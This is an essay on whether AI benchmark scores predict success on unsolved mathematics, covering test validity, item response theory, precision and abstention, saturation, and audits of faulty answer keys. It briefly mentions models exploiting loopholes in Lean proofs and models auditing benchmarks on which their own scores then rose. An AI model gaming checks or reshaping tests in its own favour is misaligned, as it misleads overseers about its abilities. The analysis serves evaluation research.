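# Does Benchmark Accuracy Predict Reliability on Unsolved Problems?

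## What benchmark scores, open problems and reliability each mean

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text, computer code or mathematics in reply to a prompt. A model's main result on a benchmark is its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right, normally counting one attempt at each. AI companies publish these figures when they release a model, and claims that one model reasons better than another are usually based on them.

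Almost every benchmark consists of questions with known answers, but people increasingly give AI models problems that nobody has solved. It isn't obvious how well benchmark scores predict performance on those problems. Specialists in testing distinguish between predictive validity and construct validity. A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict a later, separately measured outcome, and construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. If models could pass a test of "mathematical reasoning" by recalling published answers, the test would have poor construct validity, even if its scores predicted something useful.

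### How a benchmark works

Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, a 2019 collection of computer-generated question-and-answer pairs, shows the basic design. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reproduces one of the questions: if three letters are drawn without replacement from qqqkkklkqkkk, what is the probability of drawing q, q and l in that order? Four of the twelve letters are q and one is l, so the probability is 4/12 × 3/11 × 1/10 = 1/110. The answer key, meaning the stored answers or automatic tests that a benchmark's operators mark against, holds "1/110" for this question. A program awards the point if the model's response matches it.

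Benchmark questions need known answers mainly so that researchers can mark a model's responses by comparing them with those answers. Marking this way takes almost no effort and treats every model alike, so researchers can rerun the whole set whenever a new model appears. A known answer also shows that the question has an answer, so a failure counts against the model.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same design to much harder mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after a June 2026 revision that corrected errors, the set holds 338 original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.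 A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The mathematicians who wrote the problems know the answers to all of them, including those in Tier 4.

Epoch AI runs each model inside a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a budget and sometimes further attempts. On FrontierMath, the model can reason and run Python code for up to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If it reaches 660,000 tokens without answering, the scaffold forces it to submit. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns zero, regardless of the model's reasoning.

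A benchmark's known answers can reach the model being tested. Contamination means that the benchmark's questions, its answers or close copies of them are in the model's training data. One way to rule it out is to use problems first published after the training cutoff, the date after which nothing published can be in that data. Answer leakage is a broader term for any way a model gets an answer without working it out, including through a web search or a leftover file during the test. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has privileged access to part of the rest. Before the June revision, OpenAI could see all 290 problems then in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

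A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. The top score on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, rose from about 5% at its release in 2021 to above 90% in 2024. The top score on FrontierMath rose faster, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model 97.6% on Tier 4 alone, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

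### Hard questions, withheld answers and open problems

The term "research-level" describes how difficult a benchmark question is, not whether anyone knows the answer.

The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians set up in 2026, tests models on research questions that came up in its contributors' own work. The contributors have solved these questions but never published the proofs or posted them online, so a model can't have read them. The organisers still know that each question has a solution and roughly how long that solution is. For the October 2026 batch, they chose ten problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages, and thirty experts met to grade the models' written proofs (First Proof, 2026).

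An open problem is a question that no one has solved yet. It has no answer key, and often no one knows whether it can be solved. A separate collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*: Open Problems, contains questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI aimed for problems that contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though the contributors were often very unsure of their estimates. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Epoch AI's staff now estimate that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable. A model may therefore fail on one of these problems because the problem has no solution.

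An open problem isn't necessarily hard. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. Many of those that AI solved first were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten, and they were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Others had been the subject of numerous papers. Someone has already solved each FrontierMath question and can judge how hard it was, but the estimated difficulty of an open problem is a guess based mainly on who has tried to solve it and for how long.

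When Epoch AI launched its Open Problems set, its staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on both the open problems and "warm-up" variants with known solutions. The models could generally solve the variants. On the open problems, they sometimes kept trying numerical optimisation where a conceptual idea was probably necessary, and sometimes recognised the problem as open and gave up. Their giving up is curious, because it means they could sometimes tell open problems from solved ones. However, the variants were presumably easier mathematically, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a problem being open, and much stronger models have since appeared.

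Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models can find the solution or train on it, and the problem becomes a hard question with a known answer. Epoch AI removes solved problems from the Open Problems set for this reason.

### Checking a solution without an answer key

A verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, without needing to know the answer beforehand. One of the Open Problems requires a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, known as the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly test any proposed polynomial, but no known technique, including large-scale search, can find one that works. However, most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case, so there is no single object to test. Some verifiers also give strong evidence but not proof, for instance when they try a proposed general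 method on a handful of large numbers.

Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical proof for a computer to check, can be used to check a wider range of problems. Someone first writes the statement of the problem in Lean. The proof must then reach that statement by steps that Lean's core program, the kernel, can confirm one at a time from the axioms and from theorems it has already checked. If a conjecture is false, the model can prove its negation instead. Because a model might produce a proof that exploits a loophole, Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof only after another program, Comparator, has confirmed that it proves exactly the statement they set, with no extra assumptions, and has rerun the whole proof through the kernel.

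A proof that passes is about as certain as mathematics gets, provided the Lean statement faithfully renders the original question, which a person still has to judge. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may have had a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known questions, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Most of the extra length came from proving a deep result that the paper could cite but Lean's library lacked.

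### Accuracy, solve rate, precision and consistency

"Good at reasoning" can mean at least four measurable things. Suppose a model attempts N problems and presents S solutions as correct, of which C really are correct. Then:

- accuracy = C / N, where the problems come from a benchmark
- solve rate = C / N, where they are open problems
- precision = C / S
- consistency = the share of the problems solved on one attempt that the model solves again on a fresh attempt

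Accuracy and solve rate have the same formula, but in practice only accuracy has a reliable denominator, because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions. People who try AI on open problems tend to announce their successes and not report their other attempts, which leaves what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator".

A model can have lower accuracy than another but higher precision. For example, on a set of 100 problems, a hypothetical model A presents a solution to every problem, and 30 are right. A hypothetical model B presents 20 solutions, all right, and reports that it has no answer for the other 80.

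| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions presented | 100 | 20 |
| Correct solutions | 30 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 20% |
| Precision | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions presented as correct | 70 | 0 |

A ranks first on accuracy, but which model is more useful depends heavily on how hard the solutions are to check. A user who cannot check them may well prefer B, because any given solution from A is more likely wrong than right. If an expert needs a day to check each solution, A's output takes more than three days of checking per correct result, and B's takes one. But if the solutions are Lean proofs, a computer can reject A's 70 failures with little effort. The user then keeps 30 correct results from A against 20 from B, so A is more useful.

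B's perfect record comes from only twenty solutions. A model that was wrong 14% of the time would still get twenty out of twenty right about once in twenty tries. A model can also achieve high precision by declining most problems. One that presented a single correct solution and declined the other 99 problems would have a precision of 100%, so precision means little without the solve rate.

B's 80 refusals are examples of abstention, in which a model says that it cannot answer, or that the question has no answer, instead of guessing. FrontierMath gives zero for both a wrong answer and a missing one, so a model can raise its score by guessing but not by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses c points and the model has a chance q of being right, a guess gains q − c(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing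 raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. For the two invented models, any penalty greater than one seventh of a point puts B ahead. First Proof introduced negative scores in its October 2026 batch to give systems a reason to output nothing rather than something incorrect.

Consistency measures whether a model repeats its results when it tries the same problems again. Two more hypothetical models each have an accuracy of 50%. The first always solves the same half of the problems, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first has a consistency of 100% and the second 50%, though a single run would give them about the same score. They also differ on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. With two attempts, the first model stays at 50% and the second rises to 75%.

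Real models fall somewhere between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* write-up from October 2025 covers two runs of GPT-5 Pro, each of which solved six problems, or 13%. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so only four were solved in both, a consistency of four in six. (The runs used different software, which may explain some of the variation, and six problems is a very small sample.) Someone collecting solutions to open problems can tolerate an erratic model if they have a good checker, because one success is enough. For someone who will ask once and act on the answer, consistency matters about as much as precision, and "reliable" should mostly mean having both.

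In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, solved 3% of a set of open Erdős problems. Weeks later, by OpenAI's own count, another of its models solved hundreds of open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

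## When a test score supports a prediction about harder problems

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% and 3% can both be accurate because each estimates how often the model succeeds on a different kind of problem. People chose the two kinds in nearly opposite ways. Whether anyone could have predicted the lower score from the higher one depends on how much harder the open problems are and whether both kinds require the same ability.

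### What a score estimates

People care about a benchmark score mainly because they expect it to hold for questions that aren't on the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistical argument for expecting this. Suppose the n questions on a benchmark are a random draw from an infinite, unseen collection of questions, which Miller calls the super-population. A model has some average score μ across that whole collection. If n is large, the observed score s is a good estimate of μ. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

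SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and the range s ± 1.96 × SE contains μ about 95% of the time. For a model that gets 94% of the 295 questions in FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the range runs from about 91% to 97%. Questions that come in related groups make the true error larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled it.

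The argument assumes that the questions are drawn at random. FrontierMath questions aren't, so the super-population is, at best, every question that the benchmark's authors might have written under its rules. It can't include open problems, because the rules require a question's author to know the answer. The standard error accounts for which of the possible questions the authors happened to write, but not for how results would differ on another kind of question. A million FrontierMath questions would give an almost exact estimate of μ, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the solve rate on open problems.

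### How a problem comes to be open

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's January 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that people who write benchmark questions are busy, so they write problems they already know how to solve. Existing techniques are therefore enough to solve them. He added that question writers may also work outside their own field, where a problem that is hard for them can be easy for a specialist.

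Open problems are selected in the opposite way, since a problem stays open only while everyone who tries it fails. Suppose that half of 1,000 new problems are easy and half are hard, and that any competent attempt has a 50% chance of solving an easy one and a 1% chance of solving a hard one. After one attempt at each problem, about 250 easy ones and 495 hard ones remain, so about a third of the open problems are easy. After five attempts at each, which is far fewer than famous problems have had, about 16 easy ones and 476 hard ones remain, so about 3% are easy.

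The filter has no effect on problems that nobody has tried. Litt thinks mathematics has many of these, because specialisation is so narrow that perhaps ten people understand all the words in a given statement. He also mentioned that well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have very short proofs, which is mild evidence against a large supply of easy problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom filtered again for their set of Erdős problems. Bloom went through the 652 that were open and picked 68 conjectures that looked especially difficult and interesting. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. Neither a model's solve rate on those 68 nor its FrontierMath score is an estimate of its solve rate on all 652.

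### One ability, two very different scores

Item response theory, the branch of mental testing behind many standardised exams, offers a way to connect scores on tests of different difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

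P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, and each extra unit of difficulty divides them by the same factor. Researchers now apply the theory to AI by treating language models as the test-takers, as in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026).

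In a hypothetical example, every benchmark question has difficulty 0 and every open problem has difficulty 6.2. One model gets 94% on the benchmark and another gets 89%. The first model's ability is ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75, so its odds of answering a benchmark question correctly are nearly 16 to 1 in favour. On an open problem, the difficulty of 6.2 divides those odds by e^6.2, or about 490, which makes them about 31 to 1 against.

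| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (b = 0) | 94% | 89% |
| Ability θ | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Predicted solve rate on open problems (b = 6.2) | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Expected solutions in 68 problems | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance of solving none of the 68 | 12% | 33% |

A model with a single level of ability can score 94% on a benchmark and 3% on new problems if the new problems are hard enough, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the benchmark was broken or that the model had memorised its answers. The other four models in the Erdős trial scored 0%, but that alone doesn't show that they are far behind the one that scored 3%. The weaker model in the table is five points behind on the benchmark, and about a third of the time it would solve none of the new problems.

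However, the difficulty value of 6.2 in this example was available only in hindsight, because it was chosen to give the stronger model a solve rate of about 3%. With b = 4, the same 94% predicts a solve rate of 22%, or 15 of the 68 problems. With b = 8, it predicts 0.5%, and most likely no solutions at all. The formula can turn a benchmark score into a prediction only if we already know how difficult the new problems are, and we can't learn that from the benchmark.

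Researchers can estimate the tests' difficulties when the same models take both tests and get part of each right. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index this way, comparing 41 benchmarks through the models they have in common and putting everything on one scale. The method provides little information when most models solve nothing. A score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with any true solve rate up to about 4%, so for the weaker model above, researchers could conclude only that b is probably greater than 5.2.

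The 68 problems also differ in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom ran further attempts, some with larger budgets. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it settled none of 56 others in 172 attempts. If every attempt had a 3.1% chance of success, the chance of six successes in six would be less than one in a billion. The 3% looks more like an average over a couple of problems that the model can nearly always settle and many that it can almost never settle. How many a slightly better model would solve depends on how many are only slightly too hard for this one, and the average doesn't show that. The problems aren't fully independent either. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea could conceivably settle several at once, though Bloom would be surprised if it settled all seven.

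A more flexible version of the theory, the two-parameter model, adds a discrimination a to each question:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a is large, the chance of success rises steeply with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this version to estimate language models' abilities, taking into account which questions a model got right as well as how many. Suppose the open problems have a = 2, with b set so that the stronger model still solves 3.1% of them. The number of problems the weaker model is expected to solve then falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and more than half the time it solves none. How far a small benchmark lead carries over to the open problems therefore also depends on their value of a, which nobody knows in advance.

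*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that "ability" (θ) in these models means performance within a particular subject area and under particular test conditions. FrontierMath requires a short answer and the Erdős trial required a Lean proof, so the 6.2 in the example has to account for the work of writing Lean as well as the harder mathematics.

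### Why a saturated benchmark measures ability poorly

In the Rasch model, going from 50% to 55% on the benchmark takes 0.2 units of ability. Going from 94% to 99% takes 1.8, about nine times as much. A gap of a few points near the top of a benchmark can therefore hide a large difference between models, and the benchmark is least precise exactly there. With n questions of equal difficulty, the standard error of the ability estimate is

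SE(θ) = 1 / √( nP(1 − P) )

On a 295-question test, the standard error of a model's estimated log-odds of answering correctly is 0.12 if the model scores 50%, 0.25 at 94% and 0.59 at 99%. Almost every question is too easy for the best models, so each correct answer adds very little information.

That imprecision carries over to any forecast. The 94% model's true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 91% to 97%, which corresponds to abilities of about 2.35 to 3.38. On the open problems with b = 6.2, the expected number of solutions ranges from 1.4 to 3.8, before allowing for chance variation in how many of the 68 problems the model solves. Smaller tests give even less precise estimates. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score, equivalent to 40 out of 41, gives θ = 3.69 if those questions have difficulty 0. One more mistake would have lowered the estimate to 2.97. A perfect score would have given no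 finite estimate, because in this formula only infinite ability guarantees 100%. A single wrong entry in the answer key can have the same effect as a mistake by the model.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation with an index that compares the score gap between the first-ranked and fifth-ranked models with the sampling error. By that measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were highly saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a product of the index, because more questions reduce the sampling error.

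Akhtar and colleagues point out that a saturated benchmark isn't necessarily a bad one, because the models may really have mastered the task. But it is still almost no help in predicting which of them will solve more open problems.

### The evidence for a single ability

All the calculations so far describe a model by one number, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17. Factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain such correlations, tends to find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation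 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for g in people.

Very different causes would produce the same correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that companies optimise for the well-known benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often just a proxy for model size.

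The pattern was less stable when Krakauer compared models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The first group contained only eight models and the second only four, so the fall is suggestive at most.

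In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would give similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The difference matters for open problems because a model that improves on benchmarks should also improve at research mathematics in the deep world, even if nobody trained it for that, but may not in the contingent world.

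Burnham found one component that held about half the variation, plus a weak second one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out for being good at carrying out tasks with software tools but less good at vision and mathematics. He took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. More recently, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, according to its *AI in math*, but scored 164 on its software engineering index, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A single ability can't explain that reversal except as noise, because in both the Rasch and the two-parameter model the AI with more ability has the better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* allows for such cases by also giving each AI and each question a position on a map, so that the distance between the two affects the chance of success.

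A benchmark has predictive validity for open problems if θ, estimated from the benchmark, forecasts how many of them a model will solve. It has construct validity if θ is reasoning ability rather than model size or knowledge of the literature. If θ were mostly model size, and larger models solved more open problems, the benchmark would predict well without measuring reasoning. A test that did measure reasoning would still predict little if it were saturated, because its measurements would be too coarse.

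Kearns describes a standard check on construct validity. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a test of something else, such as history trivia. Otherwise there is no reason to infer a mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. The evidence that benchmarks pass this check is thin. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Checks of structure can also conflict with checks of prediction, as they did in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) for benchmarks of economically useful work.

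### Litt's case for uneven abilities

Litt thinks models' mathematical abilities are "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, and that the same question can test different things in a model and in a person. A person who attempts a FrontierMath question often has to work out that some intermediate result might be true, and then prove it. A model that has absorbed the literature already knows the result, so the question largely tests its knowledge rather than its reasoning. Litt told Epoch AI that anyone who could match the models' FrontierMath scores would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models of early 2026 were not.

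Burnham, who was interviewing him, had data on this. FrontierMath problems are rated for how much background knowledge, careful execution and creativity they need. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background and execution, but its results didn't vary with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern, though the creativity ratings may simply have been poor. If open problems are hard because they need new ideas, and FrontierMath questions are hard for models because they need obscure knowledge and long calculations, then the two sets don't lie on one scale of difficulty, and the 6.2 in the Rasch example has no clear meaning.

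Models may still do well on open problems. Those problems are open because people failed to solve them, and a model with different strengths may solve some of them easily. It may work through casework that no mathematician had time for, or apply a technique from a distant field. Uneven abilities make both successes and failures harder to predict.

Litt's forecasts were too low. In the January interview, he put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, and predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis) in that time. A proof found with AI came in November 2026. He had also bet in March 2025, at odds of 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to autonomously write papers as good as the year's best at a similar cost to human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel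 Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February as expecting to lose that bet. By September, in Li and Litt (2026), *Daniel Litt*, he called some of the AI results impressive but said models still struggled to build theories and find the right questions.

A more detailed description of each model might predict better than a single score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each task demands on 18 scales and build a profile of each model's abilities from its results. They use both to predict whether the model will succeed on a new task. Their predictions beat those of systems trained directly on the text of the tasks, particularly on unfamiliar benchmarks. To apply this method to an open problem, though, someone would have to rate the demands of a solution that nobody has seen.

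## Audits that found wrong questions and wrong answer keys

The calculations so far assume that a benchmark's answer key is right. A large share of the questions or answers on several well-known benchmarks were wrong, and correcting them changed the scores by more than the gap between rival models.

### FrontierMath's second version

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an estimated error rate of 7% at release, assumes 10% to be conservative, and reports that staff then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes in the version released on 12 June.

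| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 42% probably includes more than wrong answer keys, because errors also turned up in problem statements and in the code that checks answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes examples from January 2026. Epoch AI fixed a faulty Tier 4 grader and then credited GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 with a correct answer. One of the public problems contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

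GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 73% with the new version. Epoch AI's changelog gives no scores, but *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by abvx, also reports a score of about 72.5% for the model after the revision. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the old problems.

The counts in the table limit how much of that rise the corrections can explain. Epoch AI scores models on the private problems only, of which Tier 4 had 48 before the revision and 41 after it. A score of 35% on 48 problems means 17 right and 31 missed, and 73% on 41 means 30 right. Suppose that all 19 faulty problems were private and that GPT-5.5 had missed every one of them. Then:

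- Removing seven problems raises the score from 17/48 to 17/41, or 41%.
- If the model solves all 12 corrected problems, it reaches 29/41, or 71%.
- If it solves them only as often as it solved the sound ones (17 of 29, or 59%), it gets about 24 of the 41, or 59%.

The corrections could explain almost the whole rise, but only under the assumptions most favorable to the model. The last assumption is more realistic, and it leaves about six problems of the rise unexplained.

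A luckier run, different settings or unusually easy corrected problems could explain those six. On the same assumption, up to 19 of the 31 original misses were on faulty problems, but the model would have solved only about 11 of those if they had been sound.

The errors also affected what people thought models could do. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and guessed that this share would level off below 70% with further attempts. It later turned out that 57% of the problems in these tiers needed no correction. The match is partly coincidence, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but errors in the benchmark may explain much of the models' apparent limit.

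### The effect of a faulty key on a score

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's tasks is faulty. A model gets a share a of the sound tasks right, and the marking gives it credit on a share w of the faulty ones. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + ew

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, and a model's true accuracy is a. If the faulty tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest, and the model is marked correct on a share w of them, its score is off by e(w − a). On short-answer questions with wrong keys, w is close to zero, because the right answer doesn't match the key and few wrong answers do. The observed accuracy is then about (1 − e)a. Stronger models lose more points because more of their right answers are marked wrong, so gaps between models shrink. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a true lead of ten points is measured as about seven.

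On a multiple-choice question, a model can match a wrong key by making a mistake. If there are four options and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, it matches a wrong key with probability w = (1 − a)/3, where a is its true accuracy. This is smaller than a for any model that beats random guessing, so wrong keys still understate the accuracy of nearly every model worth testing.

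A perfect model scores only 1 − e when w is zero, which is why small error rates matter most near saturation. With 5% of keys wrong:

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Share of misses caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 3% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94% | 83% |

In the earlier Rasch example, a score of 94% gave an ability of 2.75 and a predicted solve rate of 3% on open problems of difficulty 6.2. If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, the model's true accuracy would be 99% and its ability would be 4.6. The predicted solve rate would then be 17%, or 11 of the 68 problems instead of two.

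### SWE-Bench Pro and lenient tests

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark made from the histories of real software projects. A model has to add a feature so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that also has faults.

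OpenAI then audited the benchmark and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It excludes any broken tasks the filter missed, because both reviews covered only flagged tasks.

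The instructions for one task, from the OpenLibrary project, asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

The top-scoring model must have passed many of the broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 were broken, the lower count, it passed at least 56. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, but the model could also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the project's original code.

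An outside check had already suggested that the tests were too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, covered 100 random tasks and found that weak tests were the most common problem. Anthropic's Claude did at least some of the analysis. One task was supposed to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another task, the original programmers had made the "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct solution fails.

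Lenient tests accept some wrong answers, so they raise scores, and weak models gain most. If 10% of tasks accept any answer, a model with a true accuracy of 20% gains eight points, while a model at 90% gains one point. Like wrong keys, lenient tests therefore make models look more alike than they are. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium tried each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Human experts then reviewed the roughly 13,000 questions that remained after more than 70,000 logged attempts.

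Such a filter raises the share of wrong keys, because a model that correctly answers a wrongly keyed question is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the filter keeps all 50 but only 15% of the 950 sound ones. That leaves about 143 sound questions, so wrong keys go from 5% of the questions to 26%. Expert review should remove some of them, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

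FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16 of 99 questions. Another question, on metal fatigue, required assuming a number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard.

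Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question up to eight times, and internal experts decided which questions to accept. They accepted 668 unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and a final group of experts approved 1,143 revised questions. They could not resolve the remaining 689. One wrong answer key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage causing a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

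Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Judging from the score changes, about a quarter of the text-only items got a new question or answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the full set and from 14% to 52% on those revised items. The seven models in the results table kept the same order, except that the revision broke a tie.

The repairs narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8, although the simple formula with w = 0 predicts a wider gap. Before the repairs, Gemini got credit on 19% of the faulty questions and DeepSeek on 8%, so w wasn't the same for both. Gemini may have been better at guessing what a flawed question meant, or it may have seen the published answers.

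### When models audit the tests they take

Most of these audits used models, and some models from the same companies were then evaluated on the corrected tests. According to abvx, GPT-5.5 found many of the errors in FrontierMath, and its own score on the benchmark then doubled. If auditors tend to trust the models, they may replace a correct answer with a mistake that the models share.

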